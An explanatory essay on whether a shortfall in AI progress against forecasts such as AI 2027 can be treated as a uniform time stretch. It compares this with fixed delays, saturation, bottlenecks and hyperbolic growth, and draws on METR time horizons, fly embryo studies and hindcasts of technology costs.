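# Can a Slowdown in AI Progress Be Treated as a Simple Time Stretch?

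## What it means to stretch a forecast

Suppose a forecaster writes in April that an AI system will pass some test by August, and the system passes it in December. Anyone relying on the forecast then has to decide whether to delay every later event in the same proportion. A time stretch does this by multiplying every remaining duration by one constant, which preserves the order of events and their relative spacing. Here the constant is two, because the test took eight months to pass instead of four, so an event forecast to be a year away would be two years away.

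The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025. It begins with clumsy software agents in 2025, moves to the automation of coding, and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, during 2027. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. That July, a blogger guessed in *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) that two early benchmark results might take six months instead of three, slowed the whole timeline by the same factor, and got 2029 for self-improving AI. The blogger called this highly speculative. One of the scenario's co-authors mostly agreed with the post, but replied that a new scenario for longer timelines "wouldn't be just the original plot then stretched out".

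The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, describes its own version of the procedure in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The forecaster writes a concrete trajectory, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it or heading somewhere else. If they are following it, the forecaster estimates their speed relative to the scenario and speeds up or slows down the rest of the scenario to match. The check matters most, because a speed ratio means little once events have left the path.

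### The stretch as a formula

Write forecast(t) for the level that the forecaster expects at time t, observed(t) for the level that reality reaches, and t0 for the date on which the forecast starts. A time stretch is then the claim that

observed(t) = forecast(t0 + s(t − t0))

where s is the pace multiplier, the observed speed divided by the forecast speed. After t − t0 months of real time, reality stands where the forecaster expected it after only s(t − t0) months. A milestone forecast for T months after the start therefore arrives after T/s months.

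Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to double every 4 months, but it doubles every 6. The pace multiplier is 4/6, or 0.67. A milestone forecast to be 24 months away requires six doublings (64-fold growth), which now take 36 months. A pace of 0.67 therefore makes the wait 50% longer, though it is easy to assume 33%. A single measurement gives the same multiplier, because at month 12 the quantity has doubled twice, a level forecast for month 8, and 8/12 is 0.67.

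Project managers have made this calculation for years under the name "earned schedule". The earned schedule is the point in the plan by which the work done so far was due. *Earned schedule analysis appendix* (Butcher, 2025), a handbook supplement from the Association for Project Management, gives the example of a project planned for 12 reporting periods. After seven periods it has done the work due after 4.625, so its pace is 0.66 of the planned pace. Butcher gives two formulas for the finish date. The first adds the remaining planned time to the present date, which gives 14.4 periods if the rest goes to plan. The second divides the remaining planned time by 0.66 before adding it, which gives 18.2 periods if the present pace continues. *Project Regularity*, by Batselier and Vanhoucke, lists the same two assumptions as "according to plan" and "current time performance". The second formula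 is the time stretch, and the first, a fixed delay, is its simplest alternative.

### Doubling times, logarithmic scales and changing rates

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is then constant. A quantity that doubles every 4 months grows eightfold in a year, compared with fourfold if it doubles every 6 months, and the gap widens each year.

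One measure of AI progress is a system's time horizon, reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes unaided with 50% probability. GPT-4's time horizon was 4 minutes. Getting from there to a 40-hour working week takes a little over nine doublings, which is about three years if each doubling takes 4 months and about four and a half years if each takes 6 months.

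Exponential growth is hard to judge on an ordinary chart, where the early years look flat and the last few look nearly vertical. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step along the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Exponential growth then plots as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A time stretch makes the line less steep but keeps it straight, because an exponential with doubling time D that runs at s times its original pace is still an exponential, with doubling time D/s.

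In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and the sum of infinitely many of them is 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, so mathematically the curve passes every level before month 40.

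Time horizons might behave this way. METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for it: artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task a human can, would have an infinite time horizon, so a finite horizon must at some point start growing superexponentially to get there. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* offers a counterargument. If AI systems fail long tasks because they make random mistakes they cannot recover from, rather than because they lack intelligence, then a long enough task will always include such a mistake and the horizon stays finite. METR's longer tasks are harder and have more steps, so its measurements mix the two causes of failure.

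An S-curve starts out almost exactly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. On a logarithmic scale it looks like a straight line that gradually flattens, though the flattening may not be visible early on.

### Other explanations for the same shortfall

A fixed delay pushes every later date back by the same amount, as when a train leaves an hour late, runs at its normal speed and reaches every station an hour late. A postponed model release could have this effect on AI progress. Project data give the fixed delay some support. *Deterministic Project Duration Forecasting* (Lipke, 2019) reports that in a study of 51 mostly construction projects, a fixed delay often gave better forecasts than a stretch. In a smaller study, the stretch did better wherever a project's pace held constant.

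A different growth regime means that the forecaster had the wrong rule for how the speed of growth depends on the level reached. At 5% interest, £100 grows to £105 after a year, whether the bank pays simple interest (5% of the original deposit each year) or compound interest (5% of the current balance). After thirty years, the simple account holds £250 and the compound one £432. Stretching time by a constant factor can't turn one curve into the other. Someone who forecast compound interest and got simple interest would measure a pace multiplier of 0.83 on reaching £150 and 0.47 on reaching £400, so a stretch based on the early reading would predict the later milestone far too early.

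Under saturation, growth slows because the quantity is nearing its ceiling. A teenager whose growth slows is usually close to adult height, and will not reach the height extrapolated from earlier growth, even a few years late. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that AI is saturating in this way. It fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and places the fastest growth in June 2025, already in the past when the paper came out. Later data count against this. Two months after the paper, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024.

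In a bottleneck lag, one input falls behind while the others keep their pace, and growth in output slows. A common measure of AI capability, effective compute, is the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the software that uses it. If each factor doubles every 8 months, the product doubles every 4. If one of them slows to a doubling every 24 months, the product doubles every 6, which is again a pace of 0.67. If the lagging input recovers, the episode amounts to a fixed delay, but if it stalls completely, growth slows further. The AI Futures Project expected the growth of training compute and of the research workforce to slow, so it moved its dates later than a simple stretch of its forecast implied.

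The forecast may also have been too fast from the start, with no slowdown in progress. If a satnav assumes 75 km/h on a road where the car has always done 50, each stage of the journey will take 1.5 times as long as predicted, though the car never slowed down. A shortfall is a gap between what happened and what somebody predicted, while a slowdown is a fall in the growth rate of a measured quantity compared with its own earlier rate. Either can happen without the other. For example, a car that speeds up from 40 km/h to 60 is still slower than the satnav assumed, so it falls short of the forecast while accelerating.

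The AI record contains several such cases. When the AI Futures Project compared METR's time horizons with its scenario, measured progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve it had originally published, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as a corrected curve. The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began, which puts later estimates behind schedule regardless of growth since then. In April 2026, two months after the group's grading found that progress overall was behind the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimate of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, so the measured trend was faster than they had thought even as the scenario fell behind schedule.

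By the autumn at least one trend had sped up. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the finding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's contribution to research speed was now ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

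Whether progress is "behind" also depends on whose forecast is used. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only group that had been too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months, a pace multiplier between one third and 1.

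For a single steady trend, lowering a growth rate that was always too high gives the same arrival date as stretching the forecast. But a stretch delays every milestone in the scenario. If the forecaster misjudged one growth rate, only the milestones that depend on that rate have to move, and there is no new obstacle to explain.

### How far apart the readings end up

The quantity that a forecaster expected to double every 4 months should have grown eightfold in its first year, but it grew fourfold. Every row of the table except the first matches that fourfold growth exactly.

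| Reading of the shortfall | What happens after month 12 | Month of 64-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original forecast) | Doubles every 4 months | 24 |
| Superexponential growth | Doublings took 6.7 and 5.3 months; each later one is a fifth shorter than the last | 25 |
| Fixed delay | Forecast speed resumes | 28 |
| Time stretch, or a forecast that was always too fast | Doubles every 6 months | 36 |
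| Bottleneck lag that worsens | The lagging input stops growing; doubles every 8 months | 44 |
| Subexponential growth | Each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last | 60 |
| Saturation | Growth levels off at 50-fold | Never |

The superexponential row fits a simple time stretch least well. After a year the quantity is four months behind, as in the other cases, but it still arrives within a month of the original date.

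Real measurements leave the same ambiguity. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's task results: an exponential, two that allow faster growth, and one with a ceiling. All four fit about equally well. The exponential reaches a time horizon of one month around September 2028, and a superexponential curve gets there ten months earlier, in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029, a gap of about two and a half years. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches either horizon.

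The gap can be much wider in models where AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a parameter for how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Growth is superexponential when the parameter is below 1, exponential at 1, and subexponential above 1. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, raising the parameter from 0.85 to 1 with settings built to reproduce *AI 2027* moves the forecast for superintelligence from December 2027 to November 2034. With the model's default settings, raising it from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast from July 2034 to after 2045. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be. They have since added other methods, such as extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, partly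 to rely less on that trend.

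## When the mathematics allows a stretch

A single pace multiplier gives the right dates if the speed of growth depends only on the level reached, not on the date, and the slowdown multiplies that speed by the same factor s at every level. Without the slowdown, dy/dt = f(y), where y is the level and f(y) is the speed of growth at that level. With it, dy/dt = s·f(y), and the new path is exactly a time stretch of the old one.

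To see why, divide the climb from level a to level b into many small steps. Each step takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed at that level. Multiplying every speed by s makes every step take 1/s times as long, so the whole climb takes 1/s times as long too. The sum of those small times is an integral from a to b:

time from a to b = ∫ dy / (s·f(y)) = (1/s) × ∫ dy / f(y)

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) uses the same integral for S-curves. At 0.65 times the forecast pace, a climb forecast to take 12 months takes 18.5 months, whatever the shape of the curve.

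The result also holds in reverse. If the observed path is a stretch of the forecast, then at every level it rises s times as fast as the forecast did at that level. So anything that slows progress more at high levels than at low ones can't produce a stretch.

Anyone can find a rule f(y) for a steadily rising curve afterwards by reading off its speed at each level. The condition also requires that the quantity would grow at the same speed at a given level if it got there late. Bacteria in a dish with plenty of food grow at a speed set by their number, whether they reach that number on Tuesday or Thursday. A school's roll jumps every September, however many pupils it had in August, so its growth follows the calendar and the result doesn't apply.

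The choice of scale doesn't affect whether progress is a time stretch of the forecast. If METR published the logarithm of its time horizons instead of the hours, every milestone would still fall on the same date. Whether a measure grows exponentially does depend on the scale, so people can disagree about that and still agree on whether the measure is a stretch of the forecast.

### What a stretch changes and what it leaves alone

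| Growth | Rule | A stretch multiplies | A stretch leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dy/dt = k·y | the rate k | (there is nothing else) |
| Hyperbolic | dy/dt = c·y^(1+e) | the constant c | the exponent e |
| Logistic | dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L) | the rate k | the ceiling L |

Exponential growth has only one parameter, so any slowdown to a new steady rate is a stretch.

Hyperbolic growth is a form of superexponential growth in which the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to a fixed power, e, of the level. Smith and Moore, in teaching material on the Mathematical Association of America's website, give the solution, which in the table's symbols is y = 1/[e·c·(T − t)]^(1/e), where T is the finite time at which y reaches infinity. Starting from level 1, T equals 1/(e·c), so a pace of 0.5 halves c and doubles T.

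The exponent affects that date just as much. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that if c is 1 and the curve starts at 1, it reaches infinity at time 1/e, where e is the exponent. That time is 1 for an exponent of 1, 10 for 0.1, and 100 for 0.01.

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, uses a version of this rule in its superexponential case, where each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth with e of about 0.15, because 2^(−0.15) is about 0.9. At 0.67 times the original pace, a first doubling of 4 months takes 6 months, each later doubling still takes 10% less time than the one before, and the time horizon reaches infinity at month 60 instead of month 40.

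If the first doubling still takes 4 months but each later one takes only 5% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity at month 80 instead of month 40. Yet the second doubling takes 3.8 months instead of 3.6, and nobody would notice that difference of about six days in real data.

Sandberg and colleagues write S-curves, including the standard logistic curve, as dy/dt = k·H(y)·y, where H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. A time stretch changes k but not H. If the ceiling falls from 6.8 to 4.9, progress never reaches a milestone at level 5, and no pace multiplier can represent that. Forecasters also find ceilings very hard to estimate from early data.

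### Three curves through one measurement

Suppose a forecast follows dy/dt = 0.5·y² and starts at level 1. It predicts 1.33 at month 6, 2 at month 12 and infinity at year 2. The real quantity reaches only 1.284 at month 6, which the forecast reached at 5.3 months, so the pace multiplier is 0.88.

At least three kinds of growth fit that measurement. One is the same hyperbola stretched, with c cut from 0.5 to 0.44, so it reaches infinity at year 2.26. Another is an exponential with a rate of 0.5 a year. A third is a logistic curve with a rate of 0.6 and a ceiling of 6.8, and many other pairs of rate and ceiling would also fit.

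| | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 | Year 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 | infinite | infinite |
| Stretched hyperbola | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 2.97 | 8.7 | 37 |
| Exponential | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 3.0 |
| Logistic | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 2.48 | 2.7 |

At month 3 the three curves differ by only about 1%, so comparing them there doesn't help much. By month 12 the stretched hyperbola is about 9% above the exponential, a gap that reasonably careful measurement could detect, while the exponential and the logistic curve are still within 2% of each other. By year 2.2 the stretched hyperbola is more than ten times as high as either of them.

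The stretched forecast is also very sensitive to the month-6 measurement. A reading of 1.28 instead of 1.284 lowers the forecast level at year 2.2 from 37 to 27, and a reading of 1.29 raises it to 92. Between readings of 1.28 and 1.29, the date at which the forecast reaches infinity moves only from year 2.29 to year 2.22, and the exponential forecast for year 2.2 rises only from 2.96 to 3.07. When growth is hyperbolic, a forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about levels even when the forecast dates are nearly right.

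### Tests of a true stretch

The most direct test of a stretch is to plot the speed of growth against the level reached, ignoring the dates. A true stretch multiplies the forecast's curve by one constant, so with logarithmic scales on both axes the whole curve moves down without changing shape. Hyperbolic growth is a straight line on this plot. A different exponent changes its slope, and a ceiling bends it downwards. A fixed delay leaves the curve unchanged, because the quantity reaches each level later but still grows at the forecast speed when it gets there.

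In the example, all three curves have the same pace multiplier at month 6, which is an average over six months, but their speeds at that moment already differ. At level 1.284, the stretched hyperbola is growing 0.88 times as fast as the forecast did at the same level, the exponential 0.78 times and the logistic 0.76 times. The test needs good data because, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, noise distorts estimates of the level, the speed and the ratio between them.

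Percentage growth rates offer a cruder test that needs less precision. In the forecast, the percentage rate rises from 50% a year at the start to 64% at level 1.284. (These are instantaneous rates, before compounding.) The stretched version rises from 44% to 57%. The exponential stays at 50%, and the logistic curve falls from 51% to 49%. A constant multiplier can make a rising rate lower, but it can't turn the rise into a fall. So if the percentage growth rate falls where the forecast had it rising, no stretch fits. World population once seemed to follow a hyperbola, but it has failed this test since its growth rate peaked in 1968 (Roodman, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020).

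A rising rate doesn't prove the opposite. It is also what a hyperbola with a smaller exponent would produce.

The multiplier should also hold steady. One can always calculate a pace multiplier by finding when the forecast passed the present level, even if the quantity has permanently left the forecast's path, so a single value is weak evidence of a stretch. If the exponential is the true curve in the example, the multiplier falls from 0.94 at month 3 to 0.88 at month 6, 0.79 at month 12 and 0.63 at month 24. Under the logistic curve it falls a little faster, to 0.60 at month 24. With a fixed delay, the multiplier rises instead. A quantity running four months late has a multiplier of 0.67 at month 12, 0.83 at month 24 and 0.92 at month 48.

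Random events can move the multiplier without any change in the growth rule. Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE, then ran it 20 times from the same starting point. Output exploded by 3000 BCE in one run and still had not by 5000 CE in others. A long run of misses in the same direction is a stronger sign that the rule has changed. The four latest readings, all since 1990, fell towards the low end of the range Roodman's model predicted from earlier data, which suggests that growth had become slower and steadier than the model allows.

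If a single level of capability drives every indicator in an AI forecast, they should all show the same multiplier. The indicators might include benchmark scores, revenue and the speed of research. If capability advances at 0.65 of the forecast pace, each of them takes 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as long to reach its forecast values. If one indicator instead runs at 0.4 and another at 1.1, an average of the two multipliers describes neither indicator. In that case, either the forecaster misjudged how some indicators relate to capability or no single level drives them all.

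Milestones should also arrive in the forecast order. A single rising quantity always passes this test, since it has to reach level 2 before level 3. The test is useful when the milestones depend on different things.

Fruit-fly development is a good example of a process that passes these tests. For *Drosophila Embryogenesis Scales Uniformly across Temperature in Developmentally Diverse Species*, Kuntz and Eisen (2014) filmed over 1,000 embryos at seven temperatures and recorded when each passed up to 36 milestones. Development took 33 hours at 17.5°C and 16 hours at 27.5°C, but from an early landmark to hatching, each event came at the same fraction of the total time. The pattern held in 11 species with very different speeds of development. It weakened under heat stress, when one mountain species spent a disproportionate share of its time on the later stages.

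Some of the researchers' colleagues suspected that this was trivial, since warmth speeds up chemistry. The team then varied oxygen instead. *Oxygen changes drive non-uniform scaling in Drosophila melanogaster embryogenesis* (Kuntz and Eisen, 2015) reports that low oxygen slowed the whole embryo, but the gut much more than the head. The head reached its milestone first at low oxygen, and the gut did at high oxygen. Someone who measured only the total time would have found a slowdown in both the temperature and oxygen experiments and could not have told them apart.

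Even with temperature, whether a simple time stretch works depends on what researchers measure. *DynamicAtlas*, a later study of fly embryos at three temperatures, compared the flow of tissue to the same video played at different speeds, but cell divisions in those embryos scaled differently with temperature.

Passing every available test doesn't show that every cause slowed equally. Changes in diet, temperature and genes all appear to stretch or shrink the lifespans of nematode worms uniformly, and the team that discovered this concluded that each change must affect every cause of death to the same extent. *Invariant death* (Frank, 2016) rejects that inference and gives counterexamples in which an animal passes through several stages before it dies. If there are four stages and each transition is rare, the share of animals that have died by a given age is roughly proportional to the product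 of the four transition rates times the fourth power of age. Making one transition 16 times slower while leaving the other three unchanged then has the same effect as stretching the whole curve by a factor of two, because 2 to the fourth power is 16.

The same thing happens when several exponentially growing inputs multiply together. If one of them slows to a new steady rate, the product still grows exponentially, so its slowdown can be treated as a time stretch. But the same stretch does not fit the individual inputs, or milestones that depend on only one of them.

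### Inputs that follow the calendar

The result fails when part of the growth depends on the date. Suppose progress depends both on the level reached and on computing power that doubles every year whatever happens. Something then halves the speed of progress at every level, for a given amount of computing power. A time stretch would double every waiting time, but the milestones arrive much sooner than that:

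| Forecast date | Date under a stretch | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 1.6 |
| Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 5.0 |
| Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 11.0 |

After one extra year, computing power has doubled, which makes up for the halved speed. The slowdown therefore looks like a fixed one-year delay, even though its cause is permanent.

A simple stretch can also give dates that are too early if the calendar input is about to slow. Suppose that computing power stops growing at the end of year 4 and that the forecast already allows for this. With progress again at half speed, the milestone forecast for year 4 arrives at year 5.4, a pace of 0.75. At that pace, the milestone forecast for year 6 would arrive at year 8.0. It actually arrives at year 9.4 because more of the work now falls in the years after computing power has stopped growing. The AI Futures Project had a similar reason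 for moving its dates later than a simple stretch would.

### Several inputs that slow differently

Growth can depend on several quantities and still allow a stretch if they all slow by the same factor. Otherwise they reach combinations for which the forecast gives no growth rate, such as plenty of chips but too few researchers to use them.

Roodman describes models of the world economy with one quantity and with several. In the simplest, output alone sets the speed of its own growth. Economists more often use several inputs, such as labour, capital and skills, each of which can feed back into the others. The single-quantity hyperbola is a special case of these standard models. A time stretch that works for it need not work for the general model, where a shortage of one input can hold back the rest.

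Training time is an example from AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the time developers spend training the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer who waits can use better hardware and software. If the trend at that time continued, training runs would reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029).

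Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow at roughly two thirds of its former rate on a logarithmic scale. Applying that pace of 0.67 to everything would be a mistake, because chips and software would still be improving as fast as before. Developers might also make up the difference by using more chips. AI forecasters handle such cases with models that track each input separately.

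### Steps of a fixed length

Some steps take about the same time however fast the work around them moves. Suppose each generation of an AI system takes nine months of research and then three months of training, and the training time is fixed. If research runs at half speed, the cycle grows from 12 months to 21, so the overall pace falls to 0.57 of the original rather than 0.5. The gap widens as research speeds up, because training takes a larger share of each cycle. If research took one month instead of nine, halving its speed would lengthen the cycle from four months to five, a pace of 0.8.

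Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this problem to accelerating growth. It assumes that AI has taken over AI research and that better software speeds up the search for still better software. Its central estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. But each new system also needs a training run, and doubling the pace of the whole cycle requires halving the length of that run. Developers can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to speed up training instead of making the system more capable. The pace then doubles after every six efficiency doublings instead of every five, and Forethought estimates that the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

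In the terms used above, retraining lowers the exponent e from 1/5 to 1/6 and leaves the starting speed unchanged. The first doubling of software takes only 1% longer than it would without retraining, the first ten doublings take 10% longer, and the whole path to infinity takes 20% longer. A stretch with a pace of 0.83 would make every part of the path take 20% longer. With retraining, someone who measured the pace after one doubling would find almost no slowdown.

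That calculation assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs all along. Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model in which the first training run after automation still takes 100 days. In one typical case, software reaches infinity (the point where progress outruns the model) in 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it, or 10 months if the first run takes 30 days. Forethought calls the note rough, but in these calculations retraining does anything from adding 20% to the time to more than tripling it, depending on how long a training run takes when the acceleration starts. A pace multiplier measured beforehand would not show this.

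Construction also complicates a simple stretch, because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that an AI company can rent a small number of chips almost at once, but that buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. If the trend at the time of writing had continued, a company would have had a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030. Epoch estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. A forecast based on the pace of the early steps would therefore underestimate how long the later ones take.

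These lengths aren't entirely fixed either. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years. According to Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the largest sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power. These times depend mostly on money, permits and equipment, and slower AI research would not necessarily change them.

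A stretch can therefore put events in the wrong order. Suppose a scenario has an AI system reaching a milestone in month 18 and a new data centre opening in month 20. Research then runs at 0.65 of the forecast pace, but construction stays on schedule. Stretching the whole scenario moves the milestone to month 28 and the opening to month 31. The data centre actually still opens in month 20, before the milestone, and with the extra computing power the AI system may reach the milestone before month 28.

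## Forecast tests on the costs of many technologies

Historical data can help show which form a slowdown usually takes. Researchers have collected yearly prices for transistors, solar panels, beer, aluminium and dozens of industrial chemicals, and can use them to check which way of updating a forecast would have worked.

Researchers can test a forecasting rule by hindcasting. They pick a past year, such as 1975, fit the rule using only prices up to that year, and compare its forecasts for 1976, 1977 and later years with the actual prices. They then repeat the process starting from 1976, and so on. For a technology with 20 years of prices and a rule that needs six years of data to start, this yields 105 forecasts. Hindcasting is a stricter test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a rule with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past data and still forecast badly.

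### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data each, to compare six rules for how inflation-adjusted unit costs fall.

Under Moore's law, in the general form these researchers use, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Gordon Moore's original forecast concerned only the number of transistors on a chip. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is the total number of units ever made, and it stands in for manufacturers' experience. A third rule makes cost depend on the number of units made that year, so that progress comes from economies of scale. The other rules combine these variables or add a time lag.

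One of the combined rules, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but made large, inconsistent errors on the hidden data, so the team left it out of the final comparison. Of the remaining five, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, and beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Under every rule, the square root of the error, measured in logarithms, rose by roughly 2.5% for each extra year ahead.

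The two laws give similar forecasts because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every record. Suppose it doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then also falls by a steady 7% a year, and nobody can tell from the cost record alone whether the cost depends on time or on production. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues confirmed it by separately estimating the growth of production, the fall in cost and the effect of each doubling, and finding that the three estimates fitted together as Sahal's argument implies.

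### A random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues forecast along a fitted trend line even when the latest price lay well off it. That amounts to assuming that any deviation will vanish by next year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced this with a model in which deviations last:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in that logarithm. The noise n(t) is a random shock that averages zero and has a typical size, or standard deviation, of K. Each year starts from wherever the previous one ended, so a shock stays in the level for good. Nothing pulls the cost back to its old line. But a shock doesn't change the drift either, so a technology that has a bad year goes on improving at its usual average speed from a worse starting point. Statisticians call this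 a random walk with drift. (An improving technology has a negative drift in this notation, but it is simpler to count improvement as positive.)

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies in chemistry, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and genomics, and kept the 53 that were clearly improving. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the five latest yearly changes, which required six years of prices. They then forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total. They chose such a short window to leave as many years as possible for testing.

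The model also gives the size of the errors that a forecaster should expect. For a forecast τ (tau) years ahead, with a drift estimated from m yearly changes,

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds K² to the expected squared error, so τ years add τ times as much, and a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would still face this part. The τ²/m term comes from getting the drift wrong. An average of m noisy changes typically misses the true drift by K/√m. The forecast repeats that mistake every year, so after τ years it has grown to τK/√m, and its square is K²τ²/m. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the window looks back. For a forecast 20 years ahead from a five-year window they are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the expected squared error comes from a poor estimate of the drift. (The researchers also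 multiply the whole expression by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because they have to estimate K from the same few years. With a five-year window this doubles it.)

In the hindcasts, errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were larger throughout, with squared errors about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond could match them by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year. A carry-over of 0.63 fitted well at almost every distance, which means that a year that falls 10 points short would lower the next year's progress by about 6 points. When they estimated the carry-over directly from each technology's record, they got an average of only about 0.25. The records are too short to measure it well, and something else, such as drifts that change over time, may also explain part of the difference.

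They also varied the length of the window. Errors fell steadily as it grew from 4 years to 16, the longest they could test on a good number of technologies. If drifts changed often, old data would make the forecasts worse and errors would start to rise at some window length, but that didn't happen in these records.

### Faster technologies are more erratic

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. A straight line, K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly improvement, accounts for 87% of the variation in shock size, K, among their technologies.

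| Technology | Yearly improvement (natural log) | K |
|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 |

They had no prior reason to expect this, but guess that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), a mathematical model of how inventions build on one another, also treats as established that the noise in improvement rates is proportional to the rates themselves.

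This matters for anyone who measures a pace multiplier over a short period. Suppose a technology improves by 0.5 a year, which means performance for a given price grows by about 65%. The straight line gives it a K of 0.40. A year of only 0.2 is then three quarters of a standard deviation below average, and if the shocks follow a bell curve, nearly one year in four is at least that bad. With the lower K of transistors, it is still about one year in ten. Such a year gives a pace multiplier of 0.4, which may be due to chance. With a K of 0.40, progress would have to average 0.2 for about five years before the probability of chance alone producing that average fell below one in twenty, and for longer if shocks carry over.

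### Four updates after one bad year

With log performance growing by 0.5 a year, that technology is forecast to reach a milestone 2.0 away in four years. If log performance grows by only 0.2 in the first year, 1.8 remains, and the new forecast date depends on why the forecaster thinks growth slowed.

| What the forecaster assumes | Speed after the bad year | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| The shock is transitory | Growth makes up the lost 0.3, then 0.5 a year | Year 4 |
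| The shock lasts, and the drift is known to be 0.5 | 0.5 a year | Year 4.6 |
| The shock lasts, and the forecaster re-estimates the drift over five years | 0.44 a year | Year 5.1 |
| The whole forecast stretches at a pace of 0.4 | 0.2 a year | Year 10 |

In the row with a known drift, the bad year causes a fixed delay of 0.6 years, the time needed to cover the missing 0.3 at normal speed. In the row below it, the five-year average is 0.44 (four years at 0.5 and one at 0.2), so the bad year lowers the estimated speed by 12%, compared with 60% under the stretch.

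The hindcasts are strong evidence against the stretch. Stretching the forecast after one bad year assumes that progress will continue at that year's speed, which is the same as estimating the drift from a one-year window (m = 1). The formula gives much larger errors for that window than for longer ones. The table shows the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years of data behind the drift | 4 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
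|---|---|---|
| 1 (the full stretch) | 4.5 | 10.5 |
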